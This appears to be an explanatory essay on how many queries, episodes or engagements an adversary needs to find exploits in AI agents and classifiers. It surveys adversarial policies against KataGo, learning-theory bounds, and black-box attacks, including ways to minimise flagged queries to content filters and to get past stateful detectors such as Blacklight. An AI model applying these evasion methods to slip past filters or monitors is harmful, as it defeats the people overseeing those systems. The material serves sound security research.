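# How much interaction an adversary needs to find exploits in autonomous agents

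## What counts as interaction, and what counts as an exploit?

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions without a person approving each one. Examples include game-playing programs, self-driving cars and some military drones. Many of the strongest agents run on neural networks trained by trial and error, and researchers have found ways to make such agents fail badly against opponents that are worse at the task by any ordinary measure.

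The best-known of these findings come from researchers who could play the agent as often as they liked. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) needed about a million games to train their strongest attack on KataGo, a freely available program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. They could restart it at will, and losing a game used only a little computing time. By contrast, a force facing an enemy drone sees it briefly, cannot restart the encounter, and may lose equipment in each attempt. Whether the results from games carry over to the field depends on how much interaction it takes to find an exploit, so we first need to define both terms.

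### Exploits and exploitability

The target, which many papers call the victim, is the agent under attack, and the adversary is the party looking for a weakness in it. The target's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Formally, a policy assigns a probability to each available action in every situation the agent can distinguish.

An exploit is a repeatable way to make the target fail that does not depend on being better at the target's task. Someone who trains a stronger Go program than KataGo will beat KataGo, but has found no weakness in it. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for an adversary that beats the target but loses to an ordinary opponent the target can beat. Their adversary meets this condition because it loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats.

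An adversarial policy is a way of acting in a shared environment, usually learned, that makes a particular target fail. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, proposed it as a more realistic threat than earlier attacks, which edited the images an agent received. A pedestrian cannot add noise to the pixels of a car's camera, but can step into its view. In one of their simulated contests, a humanoid robot has to run past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stands up and still wins 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time. So the blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

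Game theory offers a measure of how open a policy is to such treatment. Take a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The minimax value V is the average score that a player can guarantee by optimal play, whatever the opponent does. The best response to a policy π, written b(π), is the opposing policy that does it the most damage. Exploitability is how much the best response gains over the minimax value:

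exploitability(π) = V − v(π, b(π))

where v(π, b(π)) is what π scores against its best response. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, V is zero. A player who picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses 0.25 points a round to an opponent who always plays paper. That player's exploitability is 0.25.

Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a large game, such as one common form of poker with around 10^160 decision points. Researchers instead train an opponent against the fixed target and see how much it wins. This gives a lower bound that can be loose, so failing to find an exploit is weak evidence that none exists. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, tested this method on Leduc poker, a miniature game small enough to solve. Against a player that moves at random, they recovered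 99.6% of the true exploitability when they stored values in a table, but only 86% with a neural network.

Exploitability also doesn't measure how many tries an attacker needs. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one hidden losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that resigns every game, because both always lose to a best response. In practice, the losing line is harder to find, and they suggest judging that difficulty by how much training an attacker needs.

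### Ways of reaching the target

A query is one input the adversary gives to the target's model and whose output it observes. An episode is one complete run or game against the target or a copy of it. An engagement is one encounter with the deployed system, with real consequences. An adversary's interaction budget is how many of each it can carry out, plus whatever it can watch.

| Form of access | What one unit reveals | What it costs | Does the owner notice? | Does the target stay unchanged? |
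|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model internals | How a small change to any part of an input would shift the output | Computing time, once the adversary has the weights | Only if the leak comes to light | The copy does; the fielded version may not |
| Free queries to a copy | The output for one input of the adversary's choosing | A moment of computing | No | Yes |
| Episodes in a simulator | How a whole run unfolds, and who wins | Seconds to hours of computing | No | Yes, though it may differ from the fielded system |
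| Live engagements | One outcome under real conditions, often with its cause unclear | Equipment, time, possibly lives, and exposure of the method | Often | Until the owner reacts |
| Passive observation | Behaviour in situations the adversary did not choose | Sensors and patience | Seldom | The observer cannot be sure |

The usual labels for access don't correspond exactly to these rows, and authors use them differently. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of a system, including its training data. It uses "grey-box" for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the parameters, and "black-box" for those who know little or nothing but may be able to send queries. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) also calls query-only access "black-box". Wang and colleagues, however, use "grey-box"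 when an attacker can run the target's network on any input but can't see the weights.

For agents, the more useful definitions of access separate an adversary who has a copy of the target from one who only encounters it. An adversary with white-box access knows the model's internals. One with grey-box access can run the model on any input but cannot see its internals. One with black-box access can do neither and only observes the model's outputs or behaviour.

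Keeping the weights secret did little to protect a small image classifier that Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues attacked in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of military AI. The classifier was right 73% of the time before the attack. With full knowledge of the model, they cut its accuracy to 8%. Without its training data or architecture, they practised on a model of their own and still cut its accuracy to 18%. This was a toy classifier under digital attack, and they warn that results will vary from case to case.

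An adversary can learn useful things about a system without interacting with it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls this "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how developers built and deployed a system. A leaked test report might save an adversary many engagements, but a count of engagements would not include it.

The last column of the table matters because, as Gleave and colleagues show, a target whose policy stays fixed becomes part of the adversary's environment. The two-player game becomes a single-player problem in which each of the adversary's actions leads to the next situation with fixed probabilities, and ordinary trial-and-error learning can solve such problems. They justify assuming a fixed policy by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

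In a conflict, the freeze lasts only until somebody notices the attack. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a patch or countermeasure takes days to weeks and rolling out a software update takes hours. They call the time to detect the attack highly variable, since it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. An adversary in live encounters therefore has limited time and does not know how much.

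### Why the units do not add up

Even queries of a single kind resist simple counting. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, looked at attacks on filters that screen uploaded images. A harmless upload costs next to nothing, while an upload that the filter flags can get the account suspended. They write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c_0 + Q_flagged · c_flagged

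where Q_total counts all queries, Q_flagged counts those that raised a flag, c_0 is the base price of any query and c_flagged the extra price of a flag. Because the prices differ from one system to the next, they ask researchers to publish both counts and let readers put in their own prices.

The relative weight given to flagged and unflagged queries can change which attack looks better. One of their stealthy attacks cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. They estimate that such attacks are worthwhile only where a flagged query is about a thousand times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

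*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) works through a case on the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day per account and suspends an account after about 5 to 10 violations. At ten violations per account, 100 flagged posts use up ten accounts. A stealthy attack may also send a million harmless posts. An attacker who opened a new account at each daily limit would need about 400 more accounts for these, so most of the accounts would go to harmless posts.

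The risk to the adversary from each flagged query also changes as flags accumulate. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on this kind of attack, argues that a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert defenders. After that, the adversary may lose everything it has learned with the next query if the owner changes the system in response.

With agents, one unit of interaction can also contain many smaller ones. When Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to play Go, it searched some 600 positions before each of its own moves and queried the target's network at each position where the target was due to play, so a single game involved thousands of queries. Games also differ in how much computing they require. The same attack took under 2% as many games as KataGo's own training but 14% as much computing, because the target searched far longer before moving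 in the later games.

The interaction behind an exploit is better reported as a list that counts each kind of contact separately than as a single total, because different kinds of contact reveal different things. Even a million queries to a copy leave open how the fielded system behaves with a dirty sensor or with an operator who can intervene. An engagement with the fielded system can reveal some of that, but it doesn't show how the system would handle the thousands of inputs that did not come up.

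### Discovery cost and use cost

Discovery cost is the interaction needed to find an exploit, and use cost is the interaction needed to apply one already known. The two can differ greatly. After those million training games, a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the method from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

Different people may find an exploit and use it, and the interaction each step takes may be measured in different units. One group can find a weakness through low-effort queries and another can use it in engagements, while anyone who reads a published exploit needs no interaction to discover it. An adversary's limited access to a fielded system therefore protects the system only if the adversary has to find the exploit there. The adversary may instead be able to work on a captured copy, or on a surrogate (a stand-in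 model for the target) if the exploit transfers, meaning that an attack developed on one system succeeds against another.

Discovery includes the tries needed to tell an exploit from a fluke. If an adversary has had one engagement and won it, it can rule out only success rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level.

### The chance of success over repeated tries

Suppose an exploit works with probability p on each try, and that tries do not affect one another. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

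1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try succeeds with probability p = 5%, an adversary needs 14 tries for an even chance of at least one success and 59 for a 95% chance. Twenty tries would bring one success on average, but the chance of at least one is only 64%. A 5% success rate is plausible, since the Go attack won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two programs it had not been trained against. A researcher with a copy of the agent could make 59 tries in an afternoon or less, but a force that may lose a vehicle on each try probably could not make that many.

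Military planners have long used this formula. Wilkening (1999) applies it to interceptors fired at an incoming warhead in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*. Some failures affect every shot. If the radar never finds the warhead, for example, all the interceptors fail. He therefore multiplies the formula by the chance that no such common failure occurs. The same correction can be applied to exploits. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the fielded version still has the weakness, and that if it does, the exploit works 5% of the time. Fifty-nine tries now give a 57% chance of at least one success, and no number of tries gives more than 60%.

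A milder version of the trouble arises when p differs from target to target. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated attempts by language models to solve mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to break the models' safeguards. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over many problems, the success rate usually rose far more slowly, because a few problems were very hard. If success rates range evenly from 0 to 10% across targets, the average is still 5%, but an adversary that does not know which target it has drawn needs 199 tries for a 95% chance of success, compared with 59 if every target had a 5% rate.

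A try can also change the odds of later ones. In Wilkening's setting, a near miss may knock the warhead off course or alter its signature, which makes the next shot harder or easier. An owner who notices an attack and patches the system lowers p, while an adversary that learns from each failure raises it. Because tries are not independent when the adversary learns from them, the formula suits the interaction needed to use a known exploit much better than the interaction needed to find one.

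The adversary also has to estimate p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Missile-defence designers in the late 1990s expected each interceptor to succeed 80 to 85% of the time, and at 80% two shots give a better than 95% chance of a kill. Wilkening reports that in the 1991 Gulf War the Patriot system apparently succeeded on between 9 and 25% of shots, possibly fewer, which was well below the original estimates. At 9%, a 95% chance of a kill takes 32 shots. An adversary that measures its exploit's success rate on a copy of the agent could make the same kind of error about how often it will work in the field.

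## Is there a minimum number of attempts?

The formula for repeated tries applies to an exploit the adversary already has. Finding one is a learning problem, and computer scientists have studied for decades how many attempts such problems take. No single minimum holds for all targets. An adversary may find one weakness on its first attempt but miss others however many attempts it can make. The number depends mostly on what the adversary already knows and how much it learns from each attempt.

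### The target as part of the environment

The single-player problem to which Gleave and colleagues reduce a contest with a fixed target is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a reward, and a probability for each possible next state. Suppose the game moves from state s to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b) when the adversary does a and the target does b. If the target picks b with a fixed probability π(b | s), the adversary faces

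T_adv(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The sum is over every action the target might take. The best response to the target is the policy that collects the most reward under these probabilities. An adversary that knows the rules of the game knows T, but it doesn't know π, so it has to learn T_adv by interacting with the target.

*SUB-PLAY* (2024) proves that the reduction also holds for contests between teams whose members see only part of the situation.

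The opponent's memory is more of a problem. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) considers an opponent whose next move depends on some number of past rounds, and the learner doesn't know how many. The transition probabilities are well defined only if the learner's description of the state covers at least that many rounds. But the number of possible states grows quickly with each round included. With two actions per side, one round has four possible outcomes and ten rounds have about a million.

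Finding a near-best response to a fixed target can be intractable even in a tiny game if the target's actions may depend on the whole history of play. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) constructs a game with two states and two actions per player in which this task is at least as hard as "learning parity with noise". In that problem, a learner sees strings of bits, each labeled with whether the bits at the same hidden positions include an odd number of ones. The learner must work out the positions even though some labels are wrong. Nobody knows an efficient method. The obstacle is computing time, since a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify the positions.

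### Bounds on the number of episodes

For MDPs with a finite number of states, theorists have worked out how many episodes a learner may need. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved that for any learner with a certain guarantee of success, there is an MDP in which

E[τ] ≥ (1/3456) · (H³ · S · A / ε²) · ln(1/δ)

Here τ is the number of episodes the learner plays before it stops and names a policy, and E[τ] is its expected value. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the total for an episode is at most H. The learner guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected total reward of the policy it names is within ε of the best possible. The theorem requires ε ≤ H/24, δ ≤ 1/16 and H ≥ 4, along with some conditions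 on the number of states. An existing algorithm matches the bound's order of growth.

The factor H³ applies when the odds of moving between states can differ from one step of the episode to the next, as they would against a target that takes more risks as time runs out. If the odds are the same at every step, the factor is H².

To prove the bound, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues built a world with one slightly better option hidden among many equal ones. The learner waits in a starting state for as long as it likes, walks down a branching tree to one of many end points, and picks an action there. Every combination of moment, end point and action leads to the reward with probability one half, except one, whose probability is slightly higher. The number of trials needed to detect a small difference in probability grows with one over the square of that difference, so the learner has to try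 each combination many times. One factor of H comes from the choice of moment. The other two arise because the reward then accumulates over many steps, so a shortfall of ε in the total corresponds to a difference of only about ε/H in probability.

At the coarsest accuracy the theorem covers, and with 95% confidence, the bound is about half an episode for every combination of step, state and action. With 50 steps, 1,100 states and ten actions, that is about 275,000 episodes. Halving ε quadruples the bound, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies it by only 2.3.

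For large problems, these bounds don't predict how many attempts an adversary will need. A Go board has more than 10^170 legal positions, so the formula would give more than 10^170 games, but Wang and colleagues' attack on KataGo took about a million. The numbers differ so much partly because the theorem covers the worst problem of a given size, where what the learner finds out in one state doesn't help it in any other. A neural network tends to treat similar positions alike, so a weakness found in one position often extends to many others. The adversary also doesn't need a near-best response and can stop at any tactic that wins often enough.

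A large bound also does not mean that a particular target will take many attempts to exploit. For example, a program that resigns at the first move loses in one episode, however many states its game has.

### Combination locks and halving

Darwiche Domingues and colleagues note that if the tree in their construction is deeper than a third of the episode, the bounds grow exponentially with the episode length, H. Long sequences are hard to find for the same reason that long lock combinations are hard to guess: each added digit multiplies the number of possibilities.

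Suppose a target fails only if the adversary takes six steps correctly in a row, with ten options at each step. That makes a million possible sequences. If the adversary sees only whether the whole sequence worked, it will need about 500,000 tries on average to find the right one. If it can also see whether each step was right, it needs at most ten tries per step, or 60 in all.

A copy of the target is valuable partly because an adversary that can run the target's network may see the odds of a mistake rise well before the target makes one. In a live encounter, the adversary may learn only that the attempt failed.

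Prior knowledge can cut the number just as sharply. Suppose the adversary has a list of 1,000 candidate weaknesses and knows that exactly one is real. If each yes-or-no test rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten tests are enough, because 2^10 is 1,024. Testing the candidates one at a time would take about 500 tests on average. Halving the list requires tests that can rule out many candidates at once. For example, a single test showing that the target doesn't react at all to movement behind it rules out every candidate that depends on such movement.

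There is a true minimum here, because a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities. No method can guarantee finding one candidate among N in fewer than log₂ N tests, which is 10 for the list of weaknesses and 20 for the lock. The lock takes 500,000 tries instead of 20 because each try tests one full sequence, and the answer is almost always no, which rules out only that sequence.

If an opponent is known to follow one of two strategies, one good test is enough to tell which. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) gives the example of an opponent that repeats its action after a win and changes it after a loss. Two versions of this rule differ in what they do after a tie. A player who knows that the opponent follows one of them can identify it by forcing a tie and watching the opponent's next action.

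The number of attempts alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard a target is to exploit. Sixty attempts with feedback at each step can achieve more than 100,000 without it, and an adversary with a short list of candidates may need even fewer.

### Playing repeatedly against a finite automaton

Game theorists have studied the same question for targets with memory, usually by modelling the target as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines the machine's next action, and the other player's action determines the next state. "Tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, needs only two states.

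An adversary with unlimited time can exploit such a target. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, showed that a single strategy does as well as possible in the long run against every connected automaton, meaning one that can get from any of its states to any other. If one side's gain is the other's loss, a player that isn't restricted to being a finite automaton can push any finite automaton's long-run payoff down to its security level, the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does. In other games, the opponent does best by adapting to the automaton, and Gilboa and Samet point out that the automaton can sometimes use this to "blackmail" the stronger player.

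Finding an exploit can take a very large number of rounds. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets three points a round if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets four and the other gets nothing. They describe an automaton that defects until the adversary plays one particular sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the adversary defects, which gives the adversary four points a round instead of one.

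This automaton works like a combination lock. It defects at every step of the secret sequence, whether the adversary's move is right or wrong, so the adversary can't tell if it is making progress. With n states, the sequence can be n − 1 moves long, and for any strategy the adversary uses, there is a sequence that the strategy won't produce in the first 2^(n−1) rounds. An adversary can therefore need more than a million rounds to unlock an automaton with 21 states.

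In Matching Pennies, where the adversary wins a round by making the same choice as the target, Fortnow and Whang found a method that needs only a polynomial number of rounds, which means the number grows like a fixed power of n, such as n³, and so far more slowly than 2^n. The adversary plays a fixed series of moves and treats the target's replies as a fingerprint of the state the target has reached. For each fingerprint, it builds a list of winning moves. If a listed move later loses, two different states must have produced the same fingerprint, and the adversary lengthens its series to tell them apart. With 21 states there are 210 pairs to separate, so this happens at most 210 times. After a long enough winning streak, the target must be in a cycle, and the adversary can repeat the winning moves forever.

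The two games differ in whether the target can withhold reward. In Matching Pennies, the adversary can win any round by predicting the target's choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an adversary that predicts a defection still gets at most one point, so it has to steer the target into cooperating. Exploiting an autonomous agent is often more like the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the adversary has to lead the target into a situation where it makes a mistake.

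Exploring can also permanently hurt the adversary's chances. Fortnow and Whang call a strategy "vengeful" if it may punish the other player forever for something done early on. Gilboa and Samet rule out such strategies by requiring connected automata. Fortnow and Whang allow them, but give the adversary a grace period and judge it only against strategies that made the same opening moves. An adversary in the field has no grace period, so if one odd incident leads the owner to patch the target, the adversary loses its chance even if it was still learning.

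Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1995), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries*, studied targets in which no state is hard to reach. They measured this by cover time, the length of a random walk that has a better than even chance of visiting every state. If the cover time grows only polynomially with the number of states, an adversary can learn to play almost optimally in polynomial time. This holds for any game, even if the target picks its actions by tossing a biased coin in each state. A combination lock has a very long cover time because a random walk almost never produces the right sequence. Locks can make even Matching Pennies exponentially hard when the target tosses coins.

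If chance also decides which state the target moves to, even an adversary with a full description of the automaton may need an impractical amount of computing to find the best response. Freund and colleagues proved that even approximating the best achievable payoff is then "PSPACE-complete". Computer scientists generally believe that no efficient algorithm exists for such problems.

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty if the adversary knows what kind of rule the target follows. Freund and colleagues give the example of a target that agrees to a deal only while the share of past rounds that ended in a deal is below a secret threshold. An automaton for such a target may need exponentially many states, but the adversary only has to find the threshold. It tracks the range where the threshold may lie and predicts the target's next choice by assuming the threshold is at the midpoint.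 Each wrong prediction at least halves the range, and the adversary makes fewer than 20 wrong predictions over 1,000 rounds.

Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996), in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, reached a similar conclusion for the Prisoner's Dilemma. They first built automata that punish any departure from an agreed pattern of play and stop only when the other player plays a secret sequence of moves. Learning these automata takes exponential time. They then considered only the simplest automaton that can enforce each pair of average payoffs. Fewer than 24·Q³ such automata have Q states, so a learner can work through the list in polynomial time. This works only if the target is on the list, and its designer could keep it off by adding a secret sequence.

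Carmel and Markovitch's more practical approach, in *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (1996), was a program that observes how an opponent responds, infers an automaton that would behave the same way, and works out the best strategy against that model. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) classes such methods as "opponent modelling". In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), Carmel and Markovitch tested such a learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It outperformed agents that did not adapt and agents that learned by trial and error without a model. It also did much better when it deliberately explored, since an opponent's behaviour in familiar situations may not reveal how it acts elsewhere.

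### How noise raises the count

The tests in the lock and list examples gave clear answers, but most real exploits work only some of the time. An adversary therefore has to tell a good tactic from one that succeeded by luck.

Suppose it compares two tactics with true success rates p₁ and p₂. A standard formula gives the number of trials of each tactic needed to detect the difference:

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

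where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The constant 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The constant 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist.

| True success rates | Trials of each tactic |
|---|---|
| 80% and 5% | about 6 |
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 15% and 10% | about 690 |

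The squared difference in the denominator has the same effect as ε² in the bound on episodes. A small advantage can take hundreds of trials to confirm, while an exploit that nearly always works needs only a few. The formula is rough for very small numbers of trials because it assumes the results follow a bell curve. Fisher's exact test doesn't make that assumption, and it needs eight trials of each tactic to distinguish an 80% success rate from a 5% one with 80% power.

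If the adversary already knows that its ordinary tactic works 10% of the time, it only has to test the new one. It then needs about 86 trials to detect a 20% success rate, compared with about 400 if it has to test both.

Searching through many tactics increases the number of trials needed. If an adversary tests 100 tactics that are no better than its usual one, about five will appear to differ from it by chance at the 5% level. To keep the risk of any false alarm across the whole search to 5%, the adversary needs a stricter test. Distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 10% one then takes about 475 trials of each tactic instead of 200.

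Noise also makes halving a list slower. Suppose each yes-or-no test gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. The adversary can repeat each test and take the majority answer, but to have a 95% chance of getting all ten answers right, it must run each test 15 times, for a total of 150. Cleverer schemes need fewer, and 150 is still far below the 500,000 tries for a silent lock. But even 150 would be a lot for an adversary that loses a vehicle on each attempt.

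If the target randomises with fixed probabilities, the contest is still an MDP. But as those probabilities approach optimal play, a best response gains less, and the adversary needs more trials to detect the gain. If the owner updates the target, earlier trials may no longer apply, and the adversary must either start again or learn to exploit how the target changes. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) reports that exploiting these changes can be profitable against some learning methods and computationally intractable against others.

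## How few queries can a black-box attack need?

A small change to an image tends to shift a neural network classifier's output slightly, so an adversary can tell which changes bring the image closer to being misclassified. The first attack on image classifiers that used only the final label took more than 100,000 queries per image, and some later ones take a few hundred.

Papers on these attacks call them "black-box", but an adversary that can submit any input it likes really has grey-box access.

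### Attacks that use confidence scores

An adversary that has the model's weights doesn't need to search at all. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used the "fast gradient sign method", which finds a harmful change in one calculation:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, θ the weights, y the output the model should give and J the size of its error. The gradient ∇ₓJ is how fast the error grows as each input value rises. The method moves every value by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the error. In many of the tests on game-playing agents, this cut the score by half or more, even when the changes were so small that storing the image in the usual 8-bit format would erase them.

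Without the model's weights, the adversary has to use queries to find out which changes to the input help. In a score-based attack, it sees the model's confidence in each option. It can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the confidence shifts, or it can try random changes and keep the ones that help.

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, took the random route against agents playing Atari video games. Their adversary reads the probability the target gives to each action and can overwrite a few pixels of the screen. It rates a candidate change δ to the screen s by

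D = max_{j≠o} π(j | s + δ) − π(o | s + δ)

where o is the action the target would have chosen without the change, and π(j | s + δ) is the probability it gives to action j after the change. If D is above zero, some other action has overtaken o, and the target does something else.

Suppose the target assigns a 70% probability to moving right and 25% to moving left, so D is −0.45. A change that shifts these to 50% and 45% raises D to −0.05. The target still moves right, but the adversary can see that it is close to moving left. If the adversary could see only the action, it couldn't tell this change from any other failed one.

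The search is a simple genetic algorithm. It starts with ten random changes, keeps the best two, and mixes and alters candidates to make the next ten. It stops when D is positive or after 400 evaluations.

Qu and colleagues also save effort by attacking only the frames where the target is most confident. In Pong, these tend to be frames where the ball is close to the paddle. In Breakout, changing one pixel in about six of 535 frames cut one agent's average score from 224 to 13.7. Each search for a pixel takes at most 400 queries, so six searches take at most 2,400. The adversary must also query the target on each of the 535 frames to read its confidence, which brings the total for a whole game to fewer than 3,000.

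Neighbouring frames look alike, so a change that worked on one is a good starting point for the next. Qu and colleagues found that starting there sped up the search, and that the old change sometimes worked with no further search.

### Attacks that use only the final label

In a decision-based attack, the adversary sees only the model's final answer, such as "dog" or "not dog". Most of these attacks start with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, or labels as something else, and move it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. The place where the label flips is the decision boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues describe how one such attack, HopSkipJump, does this:

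1. It looks for the boundary between the original image and the mislabelled one by repeatedly halving the gap between them. This gives a point x_b on the boundary.
2. It adds small random changes r₁, …, r_n to x_b and checks the label each time. It then averages them into a direction, δ = (1/n) Σ zᵢ · rᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if the classifier got the changed image wrong and −1 if it got it right.
3. It takes a large step from x_b in that direction and halves the step until the classifier is wrong again. Then it goes back to the first step.

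A single random check provides little information, but averaging many of them gives a direction away from the boundary, into the region where the classifier is wrong. Moving in that direction gives the adversary room to get closer to the original input. In one test, these random checks accounted for 93% of the queries.

RayS, a cruder method, changes every pixel by the same amount, some up and some down. It flips the signs of the changes in a rectangular block and uses one query to check whether the new pattern beats the old one. It uses more queries to measure the new distance only if the new pattern is better.

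Debenedetti and colleagues ran several attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using ImageNet photographs. They counted any wrong label as a success. ImageNet contains nothing forbidden, so they counted a query as flagged if the classifier still gave the original label.

| Attack | Limit on the change | Median total queries | Median flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Overall distance of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
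| Boundary Attack | Overall distance of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | Overall distance of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | Overall distance of 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | 8/255 per value | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | 8/255 per value | 328 | 244 |

The overall distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, with each colour value running from 0 to 1. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for this network, a distance of 10 is equivalent to changing every value by six or seven steps out of 255. The other limit caps the change to any single value at eight steps. Because the limits differ, query counts under one can't be compared with those under the other.

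Boundary Attack, the original decision-based attack, needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. It needed only 4,555 in this test, probably because the test accepts larger changes and uses better settings. A query count means little without knowing how large a change the adversary was willing to accept.

### Counting the flagged queries

For every attack in the table, at least half of the queries would have been flagged, including 84% of Boundary Attack's. Counting flagged queries doesn't change the ranking among the attacks with the same limit, though, with HopSkipJump still first and OPT last.

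The ranking does change once the adversary tries to avoid flags. Debenedetti and colleagues compare the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Suppose the boundary lies somewhere along a line of 1,000 steps between a harmless image and a forbidden one. The adversary can search for it in several ways:

| Search | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
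| Halve the gap each time | about 10 | about 5 |
| Start at the harmless end and go one step at a time | up to 1,000 | 1 |
| Go in strides of about 32 steps, then search the last stride step by step | up to about 63 | 2 |

The random checks in HopSkipJump don't allow this trade, because about half of those near the boundary land on the wrong side, and the adversary could avoid that half only if it already knew where the boundary was. OPT instead measures the distance to the boundary in each random direction. This takes more queries overall, but each measurement can be made with only one flagged query. The stealthy version of OPT therefore needs fewer flagged queries than either HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT, although OPT used the most queries in total.

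In theory, under some assumptions about the smoothness of the boundary, the bound on flagged queries for OPT's way of estimating a direction is smaller by a factor equal to the square of the number of input values, and an image has many thousands of values. Debenedetti and colleagues measured much smaller savings across their attacks, between 1.5 and 7.3 times.

RayS gained the most in practical terms. On three image-classification tasks, its stealthy version needed 103 to 181 flagged queries to get within 8/255. That was less than half as many as the original needed, and a seventh to a seventeenth as many as HopSkipJump. In exchange, it made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries in total.

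They also tried it on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 test pictures. The stealthy version needed 79 flagged queries, compared with 172 for the original. But the changes to the pictures were four times as large, at 32/255, and were visible to people.

One likely reason is that a real service accepts only ordinary image files, whose colour values move in steps of 1/255, while many of these attacks rely on much finer steps. The company also sold the detector as a service and charged the same for every query, so nothing happened when an image was flagged. The test measured how many flags an attack would raise, but not whether an attacker could continue on a platform that suspends accounts.

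These counts are also hard to compare with the amount of interaction needed to find an exploit, because each covers only one altered image. An adversary that wants to disguise a second image generally has to start a new search, whereas the Go player who learned the trick against KataGo could use it in game after game.

### Detectors that remember earlier queries

Each flag is based on a single query. But a search for the boundary also involves sending hundreds of nearly identical images, which few honest users would do. Stateful detection looks for these near-duplicates by storing recent queries and comparing each new one with them.

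*Adversarial Markov Games* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) traces how attackers and defenders have responded to each other. Early detectors kept a separate record for each user, so an attacker could evade them by spreading queries over many accounts. A later system, Blacklight, reduces each query to a compact fingerprint, which makes it practical to compare queries without knowing who sent them. It rejects any query too similar to earlier ones.

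Attackers have responded by making their queries look less alike. For example, they can rotate or shift an image, which barely affects the classifier's output but may keep the detector from recognizing similar queries. Other researchers got past Blacklight by using its rejections as feedback. A rejection means the queries are too similar, so the attacker can adjust the search until they get through.

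The rotations and shifts that help an attacker evade detection also interfere with the search for the boundary. The defender has a trade-off too, since a stricter detector will reject more honest users. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained attackers by trial and error to tune the search and the evasion together. They conclude that such attackers will get past any detector with fixed settings, and that the detector has to adapt as well.

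Defenders could also hide that they have detected an attack. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2024), in *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, argue that a full defence must both remember past queries and be free to return something other than the most likely label. A false answer misdirects the attacker's search, whereas a rejection tells the attacker that it has been detected.

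Misleading an adversary is easier for an upload filter than for an autonomous agent. The filter can return false results to a suspicious user with little downside. An agent responds to queries by acting, so it may have to do its job badly to mislead an adversary.

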